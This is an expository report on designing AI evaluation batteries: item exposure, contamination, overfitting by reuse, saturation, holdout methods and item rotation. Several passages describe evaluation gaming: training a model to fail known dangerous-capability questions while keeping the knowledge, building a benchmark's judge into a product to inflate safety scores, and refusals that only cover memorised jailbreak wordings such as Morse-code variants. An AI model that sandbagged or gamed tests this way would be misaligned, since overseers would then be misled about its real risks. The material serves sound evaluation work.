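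The models were split in half at random, so each half contained old and new ones. A new frontier system is a harder case because it may be stronger than every model used to estimate the item values. Neither study tested whether values estimated from one generation of models hold for the next. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026), a method for Duolingo's English test, handles a similar problem with new items by giving answers less weight when an item's values are uncertain. An AI evaluator could do the same when using old items to test a new kind of system, although the score would then need more items.

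Choosing items this way works poorly for rare failures. A safeguard item that a system passes 99.9% of the time provides 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time, so an adaptive test will almost never choose it, even if the rare failure would be a disaster. Spagliardi and colleagues removed items on which nearly all the models gave the same result before building their fixed tests. That makes sense for ranking models, but some of those items may be the ones a safety evaluator most needs to keep. The formula for ruling out rare failures also doesn't apply to an adaptive test, because it assumes that items are sampled at random.

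Item response theory spreads out systems with nearly perfect scores, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On Anthropic Red Team, one model gave 43 unsafe responses (95.7% safe) and another gave one (99.9% safe), which put them almost five units apart on the θ scale. Among models with only one or two unsafe responses, a single changed answer could alter the order.

### Efficient tests expose their best items

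An adaptive test that always picks the most informative item gives every system the same first question, then one of two second questions depending on the answer. The Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006) describes this problem in the adaptive version of the US military's enlistment test. It would be worse in an AI battery, because a developer's successive models are likely to have similar ability levels and would get many of the same items each quarter. The developer might repeatedly see the same 20 cyberattack items from a bank of 1,000. Georgiadou and colleagues explain that items become easier than their recorded difficulty once test-takers have learned them, so estimates of ability come out too high.

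Sympson and Hetter developed the best-known remedy for the military test in 1985. The designer sets the largest share of examinees, r, who may see any one item. A simulation then shows how often the software would select each item, P(S). Each item gets a number K:

K = r / P(S) if P(S) is greater than r, and K = 1 otherwise

During the test, the software selects the most informative item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no greater than K, it gives the item. Otherwise it sets the item aside for that examinee and tries the next most informative one. For example, if an item can be given to at most 20% of examinees and the software would select it for 80%, K is 0.25.

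The simulation has to run several times, because setting the best items aside makes the software select others more often. The military's designers used 1,900 simulated examinees and set a limit of one third on the share who should see any one item. In the arithmetic test, the most-used item went to everyone in the first round, to 56% in the second, and to about 36% from the fourth onwards.

The limit reduces precision because examinees no longer always get the best item. In the military simulations, the loss was very small for arithmetic and larger for people of average ability in the reading test. But a limit of one third is lenient, and Georgiadou and colleagues cite a comparison in which stricter methods, including Sympson and Hetter's, lowered exposure further but made the scores less precise. In the worked example, replacing items of a = 1.5 with items of a = 1 at the same difficulty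 would cut the information from each item by more than half, so the test would need 45 items instead of 20 to be as precise.

*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) also points out that the method caps the use of the most popular items without necessarily bringing neglected ones into use. The designer has to rerun the simulations whenever items are added or removed, which means four times a year in a battery that replaces items every quarter. This is a small burden because the simulations need only the item values, not new responses from AI systems.

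Duolingo's newer version chooses items partly at random. Each item's chance of selection depends on its information and on a weight that holds back overused items, and one setting moves the test between purely random choice and always choosing the best item. Sharpnack and colleagues simulated 100,000 sessions with a 1% limit on each item's use, and the most-used items slightly exceeded it, at 1.09% to 1.24%. They also limited each item's use to 10% within any band of ability, and the highest rate was about 6%. An AI battery would need a limit of this second kind, since an item given to few systems overall could still be given to every model from one developer.

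Exposure limits, which cap the share of test-takers who receive an item, protect less in AI testing than in human testing, because a developer can record every prompt its system receives, while a person may forget an item or tell only a few friends. Under a 20% limit, a common ceiling in high-stakes exams, an item used as often as allowed has a 93% chance of reaching a given developer at least once in 12 quarterly sittings, if the draws are independent. Evaluators should therefore track how many times each developer has seen an item, as well as the share of all systems that received it.

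A simpler option is to choose at random from good items. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* notes that this may not keep exposure below an exact limit, but it stops test-takers of similar ability from always getting the same item. If an evaluator draws 20 items at random from the 200 most informative ones for a system's expected level, each has a 10% chance of appearing in a sitting. The test is less precise than one made from the 20 most informative items, but it spreads exposure over ten times as many items.

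### Where short tests are useful

Short tests suit frequent checks at trigger points. A developer might run one after each filter update, or on successive versions during training, to see whether results have changed enough to justify a closer look. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests for accuracy and fixed ones where comparability and simplicity matter more. For a battery with a cut score, another good choice is a test whose items are most informative at that score, since the evaluator mainly needs to know whether the system scores above or below it.

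The alarm should allow for the short test's error. If the cut score on a dangerous capability is 40% and the short test is typically wrong by five percentage points, the evaluator could run the full form whenever the short test's estimate exceeds 30%. A lower estimate would mean only that the full form can wait until its scheduled date.

A short test should not replace the full assessment before release, because that assessment has to cover every risk in the blueprint, look for rare failures, and deal with a system that may be unlike any before it. A 25-item test also cannot support the European exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, which needs far longer tests. Items for the full assessment are better drawn at random within each row of the blueprint, so that the pass rate still estimates how the system would do on the rest of the bank.

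## How test items lose their value

A random draw from the item bank gives a fair estimate when the items are first used, but the same items may give a misleading one two years later. The items may have leaked into training data (contamination), the developer may have kept picking models that happen to do well on them (overfitting by reuse), or the systems may have become good enough to get nearly all of them right (saturation). An evaluator needs to know which of these has happened. Keeping items secret helps against contamination and limiting feedback slows overfitting, but neither makes a saturated test useful again.

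### Contamination

Contamination starts when someone publishes the item bank, quotes an item in a forum post, or sends the items over the internet to a model whose owner can store them. A developer collecting training text may later pick up a copy, fail to filter it out, and train a model on it, perhaps many times if many websites copied the item. The next time the test is run, the model can pass that item even if it couldn't have worked out the answer.

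Suppose the example system passes 60% of the cyberattack capability items it has not seen in training and 95% of those it has. If a fifth of the items leaked into its training data, its score would rise from 60% to 67%. About a third would have to leak to produce the whole rise from 60% in January to 72% in April.

According to MLCommons, even companies whose policies forbid training on test data have trouble keeping it out of their growing training sets.

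An item can also leak through its scoring rule, even if its prompt stays secret. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, consider what would happen if developers obtained the language model that judges responses in *AILuminate*. A developer could build the same judge into its product and block every response the judge would fail. The product would get a perfect safety score, even on prompts the developer had never seen, but it would still let through every harmful response that the judge mistakes for safe.

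### Why text searches miss paraphrases

The usual filter removes training documents that share long runs of words with a test item. One item in GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, concerns James, who writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The question is how many pages he writes in a year, and the answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A forum post about Maria, who sends each of her two sisters three pages every Monday and Thursday, has the same solution but shares hardly two words in a row with the original, so the filter would leave it in the training data.

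*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some developers compare meanings instead. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and removes texts whose embeddings are too close to a test item's. This can catch Maria's letters, but somebody has to set the limit for closeness, and a strict limit would also remove a lot of ordinary arithmetic or, in a safety battery, ordinary biology.

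A canary string identifies a whole test file, so it is missing when someone copies a single question into a blog post, translates it or describes it from memory. It also works only if developers look for it. Finding the string in a training set is good evidence that the file leaked, but its absence is weak evidence that the items are still secret.

### Picking the best of 20 checkpoints

Reusing test items can lead to overfitting even if the items never leak. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), each of which would refuse 90% of harmful requests. The developer tests all 20 on the same 400 safeguard items and releases the one with the highest score.

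Suppose a developer runs 20 checkpoints through a 400-item safety test and reports the best score. If every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error of each score is 1.5 percentage points, so by luck some checkpoints score 88% and others 92%. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 is on average nearly 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, and the developer reports almost 93%. The chosen checkpoint is no safer than the other 19 and would average 90% on 400 new items.

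This matters most when there is a cut score. If release requires 92%, each checkpoint has about a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 89%. Short tests are even easier to pass by selecting the best checkpoint. On the 21 safeguard items for cyber misuse in the revised blueprint, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 checkpoints gets a perfect score.

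In practice the checkpoints' scores are correlated, because versions of one model tend to fail the same items. If the results of any two checkpoints on an item have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best checkpoint is sqrt(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity in 66 models that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the gain in the example from nearly three points to under two. Checkpoints from a single training run may be more alike than these models were.

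### How quickly the error can grow

Picking the best of 20 finished checkpoints is a mild form of reuse. A developer is more likely to adjust a filter, test it, keep the change if the score rises, and use the result to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because each choice depends on earlier scores from the same items.

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) compares how the worst-case error grows in three situations. The number of items is n, and the number of queries, or requests for a score on those items, is k. The formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the error grows but not its exact size. The last column shows how much the number of items must increase to keep the error the same when the number of queries rises from 20 to 2,000.

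| Queries | Scores reported | Error grows as | More items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exactly | sqrt(log k / n) | 2.5 times |
| Adaptive | Exactly | sqrt(k / n) | 100 times |
| Adaptive | With random noise added | About k^(1/4) / sqrt(n) | 10 times, or 16 with a logarithmic term |

In the second row, reusing the items is no better in the worst case than splitting them into k separate small tests and using each once.

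Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that this worst case is easy to produce on a test with secret yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote of the kept sheets. Those sheets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 400 questions and 100 random sheets, the attacker would score about 61% without reading any of the questions. On new questions, the score would be 50%.

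Such attacks are harder when each question has more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) gives an upper limit on the bias that falls as the number of answer options rises, at least until the number of queries becomes large. A four-option test is therefore safer in this respect than a yes-or-no test.

### Giving developers less feedback

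Every exact score gives a developer a little information about the items. Adding noise to each score reduces this, but developers also need to know whether a model does well on the open items for the right reasons. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method for this called the reusable holdout. It needs an open set of items, which the developer may use freely, and a secret set of the same kind. For each query, the evaluator follows these steps:

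1. Score the model on both sets.
2. If the two scores are within a threshold, such as four points, return the open-set score. The developer learns only that the secret score is close. The evaluator adds noise to the threshold, so even this is slightly uncertain.
3. If the scores are further apart, return the secret-set score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

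The secret items lose their value mainly when the developer overfits to the open ones. The total number of queries matters much less, because the number of secret items needed grows only logarithmically with it.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial data with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst compared 10,000 variables with the labels, kept the 500 strongest that agreed in both the training and secret sets, and combined them into a classifier. The ordinary method, which reports exact scores on the 10,000 secret examples, gave an accuracy of over 63%. The reusable holdout's estimate stayed within about four points of the true 50%.

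Taken literally, the proof of the formal guarantee requires about 4.5 million secret items to answer 20 queries to within five points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, but even their experiment used 10,000 secret examples. The imaginary bank has only 1,000 items in each risk area, so a designer could copy the procedure but shouldn't claim the guarantee.

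For public rankings, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a more accurate variant, the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt developed. A developer sees a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the previous best. Here is an example with a margin of two points, which is also the unit of rounding:

| Checkpoint | Score on the items | Score the developer sees |
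|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 92% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 92% |

The developer cannot exploit small, lucky gains because the Ladder never shows them in the reported score. In a simulated attack on 4,000 secret answers, the ordinary ranking quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. For a test of n items that has received k submissions, its worst-case error is roughly the cube root of (log k)/n. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a later version with added randomness, whose worst-case error shrinks with n as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight.

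The Ladder suits a contest, where only the best entry counts. In a safety battery, the last row of the table would be a serious problem, because the developer would get no warning that checkpoint 4 had become less safe. The evaluator can use the Ladder for feedback during development, but must look at the actual scores before a release. A company could also get round the feedback limit by testing through several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the limit should apply to the company as a whole.

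### Why reuse has done less harm than the theory allows

Real developers seldom behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt examined a contest to predict the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The teams saw their scores on 3,600 items, while the organisers held back another 8,400. Despite the repeated submissions, the differences between the two sets of scores were generally no larger than chance would explain.

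The best-known study of long-term reuse also found little harm, although its results at first seem to suggest otherwise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two image tests that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They collected new photographs from the original sources, repeated the selection process, and tested old and new models on the new sets. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set of 10,000 images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set of 2,000.

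They divide such a drop into three parts:

drop in score = overfitting by reuse + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet set. The main cause was probably that the new images were slightly harder, because when Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest new images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. Newer models also lost slightly less than older ones, although reuse of the original test should have made them lose the most, since their designers had years of earlier scores to work from. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best recent model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed.

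Reuse may have done so little damage for several reasons. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a model clearly beats the previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder to themselves. The ImageNet test is also large, with 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that one could test 257,397 models on it, all fixed in advance, and have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of its true value.

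A test with 50 items for each risk lacks this protection. The worst-case error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so the same pattern of reuse could produce an error about 32 times as large on 50 items as on 50,000. The ImageNet result is therefore reassuring about large public benchmarks but offers little reassurance about small safety tests.

### Saturation

A saturated test can give accurate scores and still be almost useless for comparing systems. Take items with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, and two systems one unit apart on the θ scale:

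| Weaker system | Stronger system | Pass rates | Gap | Items per system to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | θ = 1 | 50% and 73% | 23 points | 66 |
| θ = 3 | θ = 4 | 95% and 98% | 3 points | 569 |

The stronger system is ahead by the same amount on the scale in both rows, but detecting the difference with 80% power takes nearly nine times as many items in the second row as in the first. Keeping these items secret from the start would not have prevented this increase.

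A saturated capability test may no longer be needed. If every new system can explain the steps in growing a pathogen, the evaluator should assume that the next one can too, and replace those items with harder ones. Saturated safeguard items are more useful, because a sudden fall in scores from 99% to 90% would show that an update had broken something. A few can stay in the battery to detect such failures, even though they no longer distinguish between good systems.

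High scores can also result from contamination or reuse, so a score near 100% does not by itself prove saturation. Evaluators can check for saturation by giving the system new items of equal difficulty, which it will also pass if the original items have become too easy for it.

McGregor and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks on longevity, or how well each one is protected against losing its value over time. The median score was 5 out of 100, according to MLCommons. Only *AILuminate* (75) and a private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles (52) scored above 28. Several commonly used safety benchmarks scored close to zero, including TruthfulQA (0), AIR-Bench (4) and Anthropic Red Team (5).

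The ratings give points for precautions. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like is a weakness with a starting severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand testing reduces its likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.56 points. Most of the benchmarks lost points because academic researchers are expected to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

But these points measure precautions rather than how long the tests lasted. McGregor and colleagues compared the ratings with the progress of AI systems on seven benchmarks. Systems improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI puzzles, which fits the ratings, but the researchers say that seven benchmarks are far too few for a conclusion. MLCommons calls the rating scheme independent, but one of the people behind it also helped to create *AILuminate*, its highest scorer, so that benchmark's score of 75 needs outside confirmation.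 The low scores for public benchmarks are easier to believe, since anyone can download the items.

### Telling leaked items from faulty ones

A faulty item has a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or a scoring rule that rejects correct responses. It had little value from the start, but it can be mistaken for an item that has lost its value, or make such an item harder to notice. Leaks raise scores, while most faults lower the scores of good systems.

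Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 400 items. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so the test may look unsaturated even though it has reached its ceiling. A score of 98% would be suspicious, because the system would have to match the key on 392 items, including at least 12 where the key is wrong. Knowledge of the subject can't explain those matches, so the system most likely learned the key.

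Faulty items are common enough to plan for. When Zhang and colleagues commissioned 2,108 new arithmetic problems, they had a second group of people solve them all without seeing the intended answers. The two answers matched on only 1,419 problems, and the researchers discarded the rest, about a third. Some mismatches must have been the second solver's mistakes, so a third overestimates the share that were faulty. But these were school problems with a single whole number as the answer, and writers of items on laboratory work or computer security can go wrong in many more ways.

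Scoring software can also be at fault. The software for this test looks for the last number in a response, so it can fail a correct answer in an unexpected format. Zhang and colleagues had people reread the wrongly formatted responses from some of the models, which did not change the main results. A safety evaluator can similarly read the responses to items that strong systems fail and weak ones pass. If the strong systems' responses are correct, the item is faulty. If a weak system gives a correct answer that seems far beyond its ability, the item is more likely to have leaked.

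### Comparing old items with new ones

Because text searches miss so much contamination, the best evidence of it usually comes from new items. The evaluator writes a secret set that closely matches the old one and compares each system's scores on both sets. Jacob Haimes and colleagues called such a set a "retro-holdout" in their 2024 work on inflated benchmark scores.

The new arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, are an older example of the method from the same year. People wrote them without help from language models, matching GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers. After the checks, 1,205 problems remained. The researchers then tested how well the sets matched:

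- They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new. The people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes for each set. On average, they solved 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.
- They tested two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out. Both did about equally well on the two sets.

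None of these three checks is very precise. A test with 14 people could easily fail to detect that the new problems were a tenth harder. But all three checks suggest that the new set was no harder than the old one, and if anything slightly easier.

Some models nonetheless scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the most advanced models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about as well or only slightly worse. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorised text was part of the cause, though it can't be the whole explanation. This check might also miss a model trained only on paraphrases.

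Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them. The strongest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test.

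A model with no gap may therefore still have trained on the items. The comparison measures how much the score is inflated, which users of the score need to know, but it can't prove that the items stayed secret. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and others that gave models old problems with new numbers. The study found signs of substantial contamination on a harder mathematics benchmark, even in leading models, so the reassuring result on school arithmetic may not hold for difficult subjects.

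### A difference of differences

Matching two sets perfectly is almost impossible, as the ImageNet study showed. The evaluator can correct for a mismatch by testing models trained before the old items became public. Those models can't have learned the items, so any gap in their scores must come from difficulty or chance. Here is an imaginary example:

| | Old items | New items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
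| Model trained before disclosure | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Model trained after disclosure | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Difference of differences | | | 7 points |

The older model scores two points lower on the new items than on the old ones, which suggests that the new items are slightly harder. Subtracting those two points from the newer model's nine-point gap leaves seven, an estimate of how much the newer model gained from the old items' disclosure. Without the older model's scores, the evaluator would have attributed all nine points to disclosure.

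This estimate has a wide margin of error because it combines the random errors of four scores. If each set has 400 items and the errors are independent, the margin is 8.8 points, so a gain of seven points could be luck. Detecting a gain of that size with 80% power would take about 1,280 items in each set. The true requirement is probably lower because both models answer the same items. Still, a battery with 50 items per risk could find only very large effects. Pooling several models of each age, or several risk areas that became public at the same time, would help.

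Percentages can also distort the subtraction, because the same difference in difficulty has a smaller effect on scores near 100%. In the two-parameter model with a = 1, the older model's gap of two points corresponds to a difficulty difference of about 0.08. For a model at 84%, the same difference produces a gap of only 1.2 points, so the estimate of inflation rises from 7 to 7.8. The correction is larger when the two models are further apart.

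The method also assumes that, without disclosure, both models would have had the same gap on the θ scale. That may be wrong if developers have since improved their models on exactly the kind of question in the old set. A very weak older model doesn't help either, because if it fails nearly everything in both sets, its small gap is little evidence of their difficulty. Faulty items also don't cancel out completely. A wrong answer key turns a likely pass into a fail for a strong model but barely changes a weak model's expected score, so extra faults in the new set can look like contamination of the old one.

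Contamination and reuse produce the same kind of gap, so evaluators have to look at individual items and testing records to tell them apart. Contamination tends to produce unexpected passes on particular items, including some that should be much too hard for the model. Reuse gives a small advantage on many items, and the log should show a long series of tests on them. If a private item bank has no known leak but the log records 200 queries from one developer, reuse is the more likely cause.

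### What changes in a safety test

The studies above used arithmetic problems, photographs and contest entries, so none of them measured whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Some of their conclusions should also apply to refusal tests. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints inflates a refusal rate in the same way as any other pass rate, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the test covers.

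The stable rankings on ImageNet would be enough for choosing the best classifier, but they are less useful for safety because a release decision often depends on whether a model reaches a cut score. With a cut score of 75%, the best recent model would have passed on the old images, where it scored 82.9%, and failed on the new ones, where it scored 72.2%.

The direction of the error also depends on the kind of test. If a model has memorised answers to dangerous-biology questions, the capability test makes it look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary protections. If it has memorised which prompts to refuse, the safeguard test makes it look safer than it is. The second error is usually worse for a release decision. A developer could also make the capability test understate the danger by training the model to fail the known biology questions while it keeps most of the underlying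 knowledge.

After a red team finds an attack, the developer should train the model to resist it. But the model may learn to refuse only requests that resemble the wording or format of the attacks used in training. For example, a model that refuses 50 known bomb-making prompts may still answer the same request in Morse code.

A version of the difference of differences can measure this. The evaluator keeps some attacks of the same kind secret from the developer, and tests the model before and after retraining:

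| | Known attacks refused | Secret attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| After retraining | 99% | 80% | 89% |
| Change | +29 points | +12 points | −1 point |

The model improved by 29 points on the attacks the developer knew and by 12 on the others, so only about two fifths of the improvement carried over. Reporting 99% would greatly exaggerate the repair, though the improvement was not just memorisation. The last column shows that the model did not improve simply by refusing more requests overall.

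The secret attacks have to differ from the known ones in more than wording. If both sets are paraphrases of the same dozen attacks, a model can learn to refuse just those dozen, and its scores on both sets will rise together. It's better to keep whole methods of attack secret, such as every item that uses a code or a foreign language, though each set will then have fewer independent attacks and a wider margin of error.

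## Rotating, retiring and protecting test items

An evaluator can keep whole methods of attack secret, but each run of the battery uses some of them up. The battery therefore needs a supply of new items, rules for withdrawing old ones, and a record of everyone who has seen each item.

### The life of an item

Someone usually writes an item to fill a gap in the blueprint, such as too few cyberattack items in languages other than English. A second person then answers it without seeing the intended answer. This check can remove many items. It removed about a third of Zhang and colleagues' new arithmetic problems.

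Reviewers can judge whether an item is clear and on topic, but evaluators need responses from real systems to measure how hard it is and how well it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Examination boards often collect such responses by mixing new, unscored questions into a live test. An AI evaluator can do the same, but the developer then sees the items before they have counted towards any score. Evaluators can avoid this by testing the items on open-weight models, which they can download and run privately. But if those models are much weaker than the systems the battery is meant to test, they will fail the hardest items, and the evaluator will learn only that those items are hard.

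An item that passes the tryout goes into the bank, along with a note of who wrote it, when, and from what template. After each sitting, the evaluator compares the item's results with the predicted ones and decides whether to keep it. Retired items can be published later if it is safe to do so.

*AILuminate* considered more than 25 possible suppliers of test prompts, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three, who wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts. Suppliers had to disclose whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, or at most 750 across four languages. The English bank alone has 24,000 prompts, so this check could have caught a bad supplier but not most bad items.

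### When to retire an item

A designer should fix the retirement rules before the first sitting, because an evaluator who has just seen the scores may be tempted to drop inconvenient items. Here are example rules for an imaginary battery:

| Reason | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | A developer has received the item in two sittings | Retire it |
| Age | Three years have passed since someone wrote it | Review it again or retire it |
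| Suspected leak | Its text turns up elsewhere, or systems pass its batch far more often than predicted | Withdraw the whole batch at once |
| Lost discrimination | At least 19 of the last 20 systems passed it | Replace it with a harder one, but keep a few safeguard items as alarms |

The limit on how many times an item may be used counts sittings rather than responses, because a developer who has received a prompt once learns little more from receiving it ten times that day. If an item may appear twice, the two sittings should be close together so that the developer has less time to train on it. Reusing a January item in April gives the developer three months, compared with a year if it returns the following January.

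Test items can become outdated even if nobody has used them. For example, an item about a flaw in hospital software stops being useful when hospitals replace the software.

A single surprising pass is poor evidence of a leak. In the earlier example, a system at θ = 0 had an 18% chance of passing the item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. It should pass three or four out of 20 such items, and if the items are unrelated, it would pass ten or more by luck only about 0.1% of the time. The evaluator should therefore look for leaks in batches of items with a common history, such as the same supplier or the same storage, and withdraw the whole batch if it appears to have leaked, because of that common history.

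Some items will also meet the last rule by chance. If 1,000 items each have a true pass rate of 80% and the systems' results are independent, about 69 will do so. That waste is tolerable because items with an 80% pass rate aren't very informative about strong systems. If the rule instead required all of ten systems to pass, the number would rise to about 107.

The average score on a whole test is steadier than the result on one item, so it can support a simpler rule. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which uses public benchmarks to track AI progress for an economic index, drops a benchmark in the next annual cycle if the top five models average above 90% on it. The old and new benchmark sets overlap for 90 days. An evaluator could apply the same limit to a row of the blueprint, though a yearly review may be too slow for a battery that runs every quarter.

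MLCommons plans to rotate prompts according to their measured performance rather than on a fixed schedule. It will look for prompts that have stopped separating systems, prompts that nearly every system passes, and prompts whose results have begun to rise and fall together. This avoids discarding good prompts. But a problem shows up in the statistics only after it has affected some scores, and a slow leak of prompts can look like real improvement in the systems. Limits on a prompt's age and number of uses are a useful backstop because they apply even if nobody notices a problem.

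### How many new items a year

The number of new items needed each year is

new items = forms × items per form × (1 − share of anchors) / uses allowed

An evaluator might use four test forms a year, each with 1,000 items, including 200 anchors that stay in several forms. The other 800 places on each form add up to 3,200 a year. Filling them takes 3,200 new items if each item may appear only once, or 1,600 if each may appear twice.

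| | Each item used once | Each item used twice |
|---|---|---|
| New items a year | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Life of a bank of 24,000 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Life if 10% of the remaining bank is also lost each year | 5.3 years | 8.7 years |

The last row allows for leaks, faults and items that go out of date. These losses make a large bank a lot of work to maintain. Keeping 24,000 items at a 10% loss rate means replacing 2,400 a year, more than the 1,600 that the forms use. The evaluator would need 4,000 acceptable items a year and, if a third fail review, 6,000 drafts. A bank of 4,800, enough for three years, would lose only 480 a year and need 3,120 drafts a year. It's usually better to keep a few years' supply and write steadily than to build one huge bank at the start.

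A large bank can also run short of items for one row of the blueprint. Suppose the bank of 24,000 contains only 300 long cyberattack tasks, and each form needs 50 of them that aren't anchors. Those tasks will run out in 18 months if each appears once, or in three years if each appears twice, while thousands of other items are still unused.

### AILuminate's bank and its upkeep

Half of the 24,000 prompts in *AILuminate* form a practice set, of which 10% is public and the rest is available on request. The other 12,000, with 1,000 for each of the 12 hazards, are confidential and determine the grades. At the rate in the example, 12,000 items would last 7.5 or 3.75 years. The developers also have an undisclosed number of reserve prompts, which they can rotate into the official set to watch for signs of overfitting.

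If a graded run uses the whole official set, every company whose system is tested over the internet will have received all 12,000 prompts after that run. Only the reserve prompts will still be new to the company, so the number of reserves matters more than the size of the official set.

Under *AILuminate*'s rules, companies that publish a result from a superseded version of the test must prominently call it obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. They also can't advertise a tested system's grade after changing the system's filters or system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). Companies that break the rules can be permanently banned, but checking compliance depends partly on their own declarations.

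Few benchmarks get this much upkeep. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, found that maintenance was uneven and argues that stewardship should count as part of a benchmark's quality. In April 2026, MLCommons announced a more ambitious arrangement, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, and said it was building the first working parts that year.

| Part | Status |
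|---|---|
| Confidential official set and reserve prompts | In place since version 1.0 |
| Agreements with AI companies that allow test prompts through | Apparently in place |
| Rotation based on each prompt's statistics | Planned or under construction |
| Rebalancing of the bank after every addition or removal | Planned or under construction |
| A record of who wrote each prompt, when, how and why | Planned or under construction |
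| Public contributors, with a process for qualifying them | Planned or under construction |
| Human review of prompts on which the automated judges struggle | Planned or under construction |

To rebalance the bank after prompts are retired or added, the software recalculates the coverage of each hazard, the range of difficulty and the variety of language. If a hazard now has too few prompts, writers are asked to produce more for it in the next round.

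Letting the public write test prompts should make the prompts more varied, but it also makes them harder to keep secret, because contributors could post or sell the ones they write. MLCommons compares its tiers of contributors to those of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's contributors have nothing to keep secret. Showing contributors only their own prompts would limit the damage from a leak, since a dishonest contributor who wrote 20 prompts could leak those 20 but not the whole bank.

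MLCommons also promised a technical paper with the criteria for selecting prompts and qualifying contributors, but it does not appear to have published it yet. Until it does, outsiders can't check, for example, how far a prompt's discrimination has to fall before the prompt is removed from the test.

### How far to trust the BenchRisk ratings

The claim that *AILuminate* is built to last better than its rivals rests on the longevity score of 75 that McGregor and colleagues gave it under their BenchRisk rating scheme. While reading the documentation of 26 benchmarks, they listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions.

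Each way a benchmark can fail has a severity and a likelihood, and the likelihood starts at 1. The benchmark earns points according to how much its precautions reduce the product of the two. Precautions compound, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. The points for longevity and four other qualities, such as correctness and coverage, are converted to separate scores from 0 to 100.

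All these scores depend on expert judgement, since the researchers estimated every severity and the effect of every precaution. Five of them separately judged which of 196 precautions were in place for BBQ, a test of social bias, and agreed unanimously on 117. Their overall agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exercise tested only that judgement, and another group might also choose different severities.

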